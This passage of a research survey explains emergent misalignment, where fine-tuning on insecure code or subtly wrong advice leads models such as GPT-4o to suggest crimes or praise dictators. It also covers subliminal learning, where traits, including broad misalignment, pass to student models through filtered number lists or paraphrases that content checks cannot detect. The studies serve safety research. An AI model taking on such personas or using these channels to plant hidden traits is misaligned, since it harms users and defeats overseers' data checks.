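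Training one set of Goggles took 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 190 chip-hours. A trainer has to repeat this for every new frame, base model and LoRA configuration. Penman used only Qwen3-8B, so it is unknown whether the method works for larger models or for full fine-tuning. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate, and the model may not learn the frame if the rate is lower than the one used to train the Goggles. In the long runs, the Goggles corrected every update from the planted documents, so those runs did not test whether the frame would survive later training on such documents without the Goggles.

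A simpler method, in-context distillation, did about as well on the two subjects where Penman tried it. It uses the same kind of teacher but no Goggles. While the model trains on the documents, a second loss pulls its answers to questions about them towards those of the teacher, which has the fictional label in its prompt. This gives the model examples of how to talk about the claim when it is known to be false, which labeled documents lack. At least 90% of the model's answers about Sheeran treated the claim as false, as did all of its answers about the dentist.

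In-context distillation needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman did not run it on the 74 smaller subjects because they would have needed about 1,000 questions. Goggles, once trained, need no new questions or answers. Distillation is easier for a few known falsehoods, and Goggles would be worth training only for a large or changing collection of documents. Both methods require the trainer to know which documents are false.

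Penman hopes Goggles could also let developers train a model on examples of misaligned behavior without the model adopting that behavior. The experiments covered only factual claims, and Goggles may work less well on dispositions.

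## How narrow bad examples change a model's general character

Training a model on a false claim mostly changes what it says about related subjects, but training it on a narrow set of bad examples can cause emergent misalignment, where its behavior also changes on subjects the examples never mention. Betley and colleagues reported the first case in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed programming answers, it began to recommend crimes and praise dictators. Someone training a model to write flawed code, for example to test security software, would not want this change in its character.

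### Insecure code and the security class

The training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws. Betley and colleagues then gave the model open-ended prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" or a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold kept gibberish out of the count.

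Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model misbehaved at a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved in general.

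Two controls narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Most of the misalignment also disappeared when the training answers contained the same flawed code but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect. The user's request changes what the answer implies about its writer, because supplying flawed code for a class doesn't involve the bad intentions of someone who hides a flaw from a person who trusts them.

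There is a simpler possible explanation. A request for flawed code makes flawed code more likely before any training, so the errors are smaller and the model learns less. Nadaf tested a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, in a way that largely excludes this. For questions unrelated to code, Nadaf measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, then calculated how the first step of training would change this margin:

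⟨∇ margin, u⟩

This is the same kind of product that predicts how learning one token changes another. The step u moves every weight up or down by the same amount, so a weaker overall error signal does not make the step smaller. In 69% of the groups of questions, the step on insecure code still raised the margin more than the step on the same code with the educational request.

But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two steps had in common, and it did not carry through to the model's behavior. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. So the educational control, which worked for GPT-4o, failed in this model. Intent seems to affect the direction of learning from the start, but it does not always determine how the model behaves after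 training.

### Other ways to produce the effect

Flawed code is a fairly weak way to cause emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They had GPT-4o write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o more misaligned than insecure code did, while correct answers had no such effect. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obvious ones made the model more likely to write satire, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

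Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't be only a loss of safety training, although such a loss may add to it in other models.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, for giving wrong answers about one subject, and it became misaligned on other subjects too. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer, so it could hardly have specified a malicious character in detail. They concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The misaligned o3-mini sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

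### Examples as evidence about their author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, attribute emergent misalignment to how language models learn from text. To predict a document well, a model has to represent something about who wrote it, so it learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would respond to the request in that way. Training on the example makes the assistant more like that character.

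A simplified calculation shows how this could make a narrow lesson broad. Suppose there are three kinds of author, each with a fixed chance of hiding a flaw in their code when nobody has asked for one.

| Author | Probability at first | Chance of a hidden flaw | Probability after three flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98.9% | 5% | 8% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 50% | 83% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 50% | 8% |

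The last column multiplies each initial probability by the chance of three flawed answers in a row and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The examples make the careful author much less likely, but the ratio between the two malicious authors stays at ten to one however many examples there are. As with capitalized Spanish, the data don't settle which is right, so the result depends on pretraining, here on how common each kind of author was in the pretraining text. If the user asks for flawed code and all three authors would supply it, the probabilities don't change, which matches the result of the security class.

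Training by gradient descent does not perform this calculation. If it did, the careful author would have a probability of practically zero after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

There is some evidence for it inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice or code, and added each one to the original model. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several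 of the other influential features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

The researchers found these features by looking for what had changed in models that were already misaligned and then keeping the features that affected misalignment most. This shows that the features can control the behavior, but not that training spread the behavior through them.

### Why training might prefer the broad solution

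The author calculation assumes that broadly malicious authors are more common than narrowly malicious ones. Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed in 2026 that broad misalignment is also easier to learn. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they argue that general misalignment is more stable than task-specific misalignment, reaches a lower loss, and affects the prediction of pretraining text more. This may be because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognize when the topic is medicine. A general shift towards bad advice fits the medical examples without that second step, and gradient descent often favors the smaller change.

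This is compatible with the persona explanation. A model may find the broad solution easily because pretraining has already given it a representation of a malicious character. But the loss still constrains changes to the persona. Nadaf looked for a direction in the weights along which the persona could change without raising the loss, and found none. The loss's curvature was about seven times as high along the persona directions as along random ones.

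### How far the effect reaches

Not every question elicits bad behavior from a misaligned model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that one can predict which questions will, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and recorded the activation of the original model at the last token of each. They did the same for the prompts in the training set and averaged the results. The distance of a new prompt x from the training data was then

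1 − cos(x, average training prompt)

where the cosine is 1 if two activations point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts nearer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models the correlation was close to zero. Li and colleagues calculated these figures from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted the scores of individual questions from earlier activations and could explain 20% to 50% of the variance.

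The form of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a function returned the bad recommendation, and rewrote insecure code as advice. They did the same with conversations about odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. With the same content, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower when the data were in code form. Most of the test questions asked for advice or opinions, which may explain why insecure code causes less misalignment than bad advice.

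Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil persona. When a system prompt told an unmodified model to be evil, its harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. Different datasets also do not always produce the same internal change. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

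Characters that differ by dataset and emerge more strongly in some contexts fit these results better than a single evil character that any bad data would select, which is hard to reconcile with them. Similarity to the training data predicts where a fine-tuned model's behavior will change, but it leaves an important part of the effect unexplained. A model that had only learned to write insecure code would have no reason to praise a dictator when asked a question similar to its training data. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change the harmfulness score of the answers considerably without changing the question's meaning, and distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes.

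### Removing the persona during training

A stronger test of the persona explanation is to identify the persona before any misaligned model exists and then prevent training from using it. Nadaf did this in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-14B. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then processed that response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the residual stream had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated domains and kept the four strongest directions in each. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

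Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at three layers. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, this replaces each activation h with

h − VVᵀh

In other experiments, Nadaf removed the subspace from a finished model, added it to a model without fine-tuning, or kept weight updates from pointing along it. The experiments did not all use the same setup, so each result has its own comparison.

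| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Persona removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Persona removed from activations of the finished model | Reduced by 36% | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Persona added to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% without it, no increase with a random vector |
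| Persona removed from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

The first and third rows are the best causal evidence for the persona explanation. The subspace predated the bad examples, the model did not become misaligned without it, and adding it produced misalignment without any training. The comparison with random subspaces makes it unlikely that just any similar disturbance would have had these effects, though the random subspaces probably carried less of the model's activity.

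The last row is a reason not to treat activations and weights as interchangeable. Nadaf interprets this result to mean that the weight changes responsible for the new character point in other directions and produce the persona in the activations only indirectly. But the two kinds of removal involved training different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact.

Removing the persona failed as a method of selective generalization. The share of bad answers within the training subject fell from 90% to zero, so the model had learned neither the broad trait nor the narrow one. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment in particular or the ability to represent any bad character. Giving reckless medical advice may itself be part of the character, in which case no method could fully remove the character and keep the advice. The experiment also used only one model, which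 had already had instruction training, so it doesn't show that the persona comes from pretraining.

Another of Nadaf's experiments tested the persona explanation against the view that broad misbehavior is an accidental by-product of many small weight changes. If examples act as evidence about their author, as the persona explanation holds, the same amount of bad data should have a larger effect when it covers several domains. Nadaf kept the total at about 230,000 tokens and spread it over four domains. The mixed data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than expected from adding up the separately trained changes, and more than an equally varied set of good examples did. But the excess was small, and the rate of misaligned answers (27%) was not reliably higher than the average for single domains (15%).

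### Stopping before the character changes

In all these explanations, the narrow skill and the broad character are closely connected, but a model may still learn one sooner than the other. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds. They compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

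GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one.

The models that became misaligned often did so after they had learned most of the task. The researchers saved each model every few steps during about 40 steps of training, then looked for the last version whose alignment was not significantly worse than that of its secure-code counterpart. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8, when it had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill in one run and all of it in the other. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI does not give customers intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead trained it at 3% of the default learning rate. It kept 97.7% of the skill and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

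Bad medical advice gave a much less encouraging result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average 39% of the way through training, and no run could keep 90% of the skill without misalignment. Many of the test sentences were about harm and safety, so they overlapped with what the medical answers taught directly. Seven of the models also became less truthful on a separate test. Stopping early could avoid this drop in truthfulness in four of the six cases the researchers analyzed, while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

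Zhang and colleagues reported a less hopeful result in June 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down, to see whether any schedule would produce a narrower solution, meaning a run with lower training loss than another run but clearly better behavior on other subjects. With only 24 test questions, some pairs of runs seemed to meet this definition, with differences of up to 19 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest differences were between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Training loss largely determined how misaligned a model became, regardless of the schedule.

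The two findings may be compatible. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how well a model had learned to write insecure code, and that score can level off while the loss keeps falling. Stopping early would then leave the loss higher, which Zhang and colleagues' results also associate with less misalignment. A small difference near the top of a score can also go with a large difference in behavior outside the training subject. On the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between behavior inside and outside the subject, with the same illustrative slope and intercept as before, a fall from 99.9% to 97.6% inside goes with a fall from 91% to 75% outside. The type of data may matter as well, since financial advice resembles the medical advice for which early stopping did not work. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model and one dataset, and none of their schedules actively favored a narrow solution.

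A trainer who stops too late can try to reverse the change. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but it depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, their models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Nadaf notes that the length mismatch was in the good answers written for that study, so it doesn't necessarily undermine earlier results. Even if a model behaves well on ordinary questions, a cue from the training data might still bring the misalignment back.

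### What a misalignment rate leaves out

Studies of emergent misalignment often reduce a model's behavior to one rate on a small set of questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to show what such a rate misses. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, and it leaves out any item on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior it compares the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

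(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the score is 0.5, because the rate has risen halfway from 60% to 100%. The researchers also measured general ability and coherence, and trained nearly every model a second time on good answers to the same prompts. These control models hardly changed, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test prompts can explain the effect.

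Domingues and colleagues applied the benchmark to 8 open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Rates on the usual eight questions tracked how much a model had changed overall fairly well (rank correlation 0.84), but were much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but a score of 0.18 for discrimination. Training on one set of wrong mathematical answers also produced a rate of zero, but a score of 0.31 for deception.

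The benchmark also makes it less clear which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size. Their most susceptible model, Ministral 3, had 14 billion parameters, while Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, barely changed. However, the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for code came mainly from models above 200 billion. Ministral 3 also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for some of its apparent misalignment. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because its unusual architecture meant that LoRA could modify only parts of many layers. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences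 between models may be due to chance.

Which version of a model looks safe for early stopping depends on the test used. Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment or a loss of truthfulness in 15 cases after code training, but only five had both. Llama 3.1 8B never became significantly misaligned on their main test, but in one run it was significantly less truthful soon after step 20.

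## Traits carried by text that does not mention them

A careful reader could find the fault in insecure code or bad medical advice before a model trains on it, but a model can also pick up a trait that nobody can find in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A student model trains on text from a teacher model and acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the text has nothing to do with that trait. A later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

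### Owls in lists of numbers

In their best-known experiment, the trait was a love of owls:

1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt stating that it loves owls and that owls are its favorite animal.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists, then asked it in many different ways for its favorite animal.

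The students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Code and written-out mathematical reasoning could also pass on traits. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned the teacher to be broadly misaligned. Students trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

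*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither language-model judges nor a model with hundreds of the examples in its prompt could identify the animal. Fine-tuning on the examples had an effect that putting them in the prompt did not, as with the distances to "City 50337". But anyone with a map could use those distances to find Paris, while the numbers in these examples seem to have no meaning that a different reader could recover.

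Numbers that transfer a trait between copies of one model do not transfer it even to closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a copy of the same model that favored cats, and the rate at which it named cats rose from 2% to 68%. When they trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same numbers, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer, failed in both directions.

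### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the student has to be so similar to the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates it as a result about the student's first training step. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, and that the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which can be about anything.

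Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each of these outputs responds to each weight. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

⟨Δ, JᵀJΔ⟩ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, a student step that overlaps with that change also lowers the same loss.

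For example, suppose both models output w₁ − 3w₂ on some input, and training the teacher to favor owls changed its weights by (2, 1). The teacher's output falls by 1. To match it, the student changes its weights in proportion to (−1, 3). The first weight moves the wrong way, but the overlap with the teacher's change is 2 · (−1) + 1 · 3 = 1, so on balance the student moves toward the teacher. In a student with a different starting point, the same output may depend on the weights differently, for example as w₁ + 3w₂. To lower that output, the student changes its weights in proportion to (−1, −3). The overlap is then −5, so this student moves against the teacher's change.

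The theorem guarantees which direction the student moves but not how far, and it covers only one small training step. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. This is true of the misaligned teacher, but the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

For prompted teachers, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer another argument. Suppose a teacher with the system prompt s* wrote the data, and someone computes the average loss of the same model on this data under some other prompt s. That loss is

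H + KL(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s))

where H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's answers. The KL term is zero when s is s* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. Unlimited, unfiltered number lists would therefore identify the prompt about owls. This establishes that the information is in the data, but not that fine-tuning will make use of it.

### From one step to thousands

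Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, where the theorem's assumptions are easier to check. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. This training sets no target for the extra outputs, but they change anyway because they share the earlier layers with the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only on images of random noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

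Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times. The students had never trained on a digit or a label, yet on average they classified 55% of the digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, the student's update overlapped with the direction that improves digit classification. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. So a very weak overlap, repeated over many steps, caused the transfer. To use this removal as a defense, a trainer would need examples that demonstrate the unwanted trait.

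A derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, connects the extra outputs to the digit outputs directly. In the one-step case, the student's digit scores change by about

η · η_T · MMᵀ(−∇ℓ)

Here η and η_T are the learning rates of student and teacher, and −∇ℓ is the direction in which the digit scores should move to reduce the teacher's loss. Mᵀ describes how the teacher's training on digits changes the extra outputs, and M describes how matching those outputs changes the student's digit scores. A matrix multiplied by its own transpose can shrink or erase a direction but cannot reverse it, so the student's scores do not move in a direction that would increase the teacher's loss. The rank of MMᵀ is at most the number of extra outputs, which limits how much they can transfer. The formula also suggests that noise images work better than real ones because noise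 activates the shared features more evenly.

Zhang and Chen tested a more realistic case, in which the student imitates useful outputs instead of extra ones. They trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student to match only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. In two small convolutional networks, almost nothing transferred. A shared starting point is therefore not enough for a trait to transfer, because the trait must also affect the outputs the student imitates. Zhang and Chen also found that students in the original setup learned less once the teacher had moved very far from the starting point, where the theorem's approximation no longer holds.

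### Entangled and divergent tokens

For language models, Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the trait passes through pairs of entangled tokens. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from an internal state with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so it cannot raise each score independently. Raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087". An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to write "owl". Zur and colleagues found number tokens that raise the scores of particular animals, and animal tokens that raise the scores of particular numbers.

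However, Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they left the entangled tokens out of the training data. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement can't explain how the preference generalizes, because a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favorite animal, which it would sometimes do if training had only made the word more likely.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the positions in a number list where teachers with different favorite animals would choose different next tokens. If the owl-loving teacher and the cat-loving teacher would both write 412, the number doesn't indicate which one wrote it. Only a small fraction of tokens are divergent, but when the researchers excluded them from the loss, the effect disappeared.

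Divergence tokens show where in the text the signal is, but not why a preference for owls changes those numbers. The model may have learned to associate certain numbers with an animal. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or the prompt may change the numbers through accidental connections in the weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on learned associations, noise should weaken it. Instead, the signal became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the accidental explanation. They tried only one way of adding noise and generally tested only eight animals, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

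If the connections are accidental, a different model would have different ones, so training it on the same numbers would not transfer the trait. Small changes to the text can also destroy the signal, as Cloud and colleagues found when they shuffled the numbers within the teacher's answers.

### Steering-vector distillation

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation of how these differences between numbers turn into a preference. They define two vectors:

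v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request to continue a list of numbers, h is the residual stream of the original model at the point where its answer begins, and h′ is that of the fine-tuned student. The teacher vector is the average change due to the prompt about cats, and the student vector is the average change due to training. During training, the student vector aligned increasingly with the teacher vector. In a control model trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity to the teacher vector stayed at about 0.1.

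To test whether the vectors cause the effect, the researchers removed and added them. When they removed the teacher vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model without the trait prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. Adding the student vector to the original model also made it express the trait without any fine-tuning. When they replaced the student's component along this vector with that of the original model, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared. The vectors are largely, but not completely, necessary and sufficient for the effect. The researchers chose the layer and strength of the intervention separately for each test, which makes positive results easier to get.

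A student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers. Adding the teacher vector to the original model lowered its loss on the cat-loving teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the cat prompt itself. The vector is a direction inside the model that affects both the numbers, in a way specific to that model, and what the model says about animals. A student that learns it from the numbers therefore also picks up its effect on animal preferences, even when filtering has removed any text about animals.

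This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the teacher vector to the original Qwen model and measured how often the model named that animal. This rate correlated with how often a student named the animal after training on the numbers (ρ = 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector did not change the model's answers, and students did not acquire the preference. Peacocks seemed to be an exception until a student trained for ten passes through the data, instead of two, learned to prefer them. Students also learned random vectors from the outputs of teachers that had them, but this gave the students no recognizable trait.

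Evidence from other models counts against this account. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers given a system prompt with students of teachers given a steering vector. The students of steered teachers learned something very close to the teacher's vector, while the students of prompted teachers did not, although their preferences changed about as much or more. This comparison differs slightly from Blank and colleagues', because the reference vector came from requests to talk about an animal rather than from the system prompt's effect on number lists. But in another experiment, Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained only a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, and the preference did not transfer reliably.

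Steering vectors also don't fully explain the transfer in the digit classifier. When Blank and colleagues froze its weight matrices and trained only the constants that each layer adds, which is similar to learning a steering vector, the student's accuracy stayed near chance. Their account fits Qwen2.5-7B well, but learning a steering vector is probably one of several ways a student can reproduce a teacher's internal changes.

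### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher can also pass on a preference by paraphrasing ordinary sentences, which is closer to how developers make synthetic data than generating number lists is. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. In the system prompt, they told the teacher to love an animal, but in the request they told it to paraphrase each sentence faithfully and leave out its own views.

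The first set had 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words associated with the animal. They then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 paraphrases through OpenAI's service. They trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt, to separate the effect of the teacher's preference from other effects of the procedure.

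The dolphin-loving teacher's student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than this control, and the eagle-loving teacher's student chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The difference was only 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

In a second set, every sentence was hostile to the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies that terrorize other sea creatures. After training on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of these sentences, the student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. Frequent mentions of the animals can't explain this, because students of the neutral teacher were trained on equally hostile sentences about them and showed no significant change.

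The effect probably doesn't come from the teacher softening the insults. The researchers had GPT-5 mini check samples of the accepted paraphrases for weakened or reversed meaning, then inspected the flagged ones themselves. They found softening or reversal in only 0.3% of the dolphin samples and 0.1% of the eagle samples. However, no person checked a full sample, so subtle differences in meaning remain possible.

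The student acquired the author's attitude to the subject even when the text stated the opposite. This doesn't establish that the author's attitude usually outweighs what the text says, because the hostile sentences had almost no influence of their own in this task. Paraphrasing may give a model little reason to change its opinion of dolphins. Still, the result means that checking the content of synthetic data is not enough. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

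### How fragile the effect is

Training settings that seem unrelated to a trait can determine whether it transfers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA addition in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the effect first grew and then shrank as the rank increased. For cats it was strongest at rank 8, where the student named cats in 39% of its answers. At rank 256 the rate was 1.2%, below the original model's 9.5%. For other animals the effect peaked at higher ranks, so an experimenter who tried only rank 8 would underestimate how many preferences can transfer. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, under which Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

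The system prompt matters as much as the rank. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students under either this prompt or a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, then tested them under different prompts. The table shows the share of answers that named the wolf, which was 8.9% for the original model.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
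|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 95.7–97.9% from rank 4 to 32 | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

At rank 32, emptying the system prompt reduced the rate at which students named the wolf from 50.4% to 12.9%. The remaining 12.9% may be the model's usual rate without a system prompt rather than transfer, since students trained under the ChatGPT prompt also named the wolf about 13% of the time when the prompt was empty. Matching prompts did not guarantee transfer, because students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt almost never named cats.

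Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular words in the prompt. When they switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles. When they switched it on everywhere else, most of the preference disappeared. This is conditionalization, with the default prompt as the cue, so a tester who left out that prompt could wrongly conclude that the numbers had been harmless.

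Results also differ between studies for unexplained reasons. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, while in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, prompted teachers raised its preference for the target animal to nearly 100%. Blank and colleagues found that transfer in language models required an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer with plain gradient descent, a result Blank and colleagues could not reproduce.

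### Is it only an artifact of LoRA?

Subliminal learning does not depend on LoRA in general, since it also occurred in the digit classifier, where all the weights were free to change. The theorem doesn't assume LoRA either. But it guarantees only that the student's first training step does not lead away from a fine-tuned teacher. Any movement toward the teacher may be too small to give a fully fine-tuned language model the teacher's preference for owls. A model that can change all its weights may also have easier ways to fit the number lists than learning that preference.

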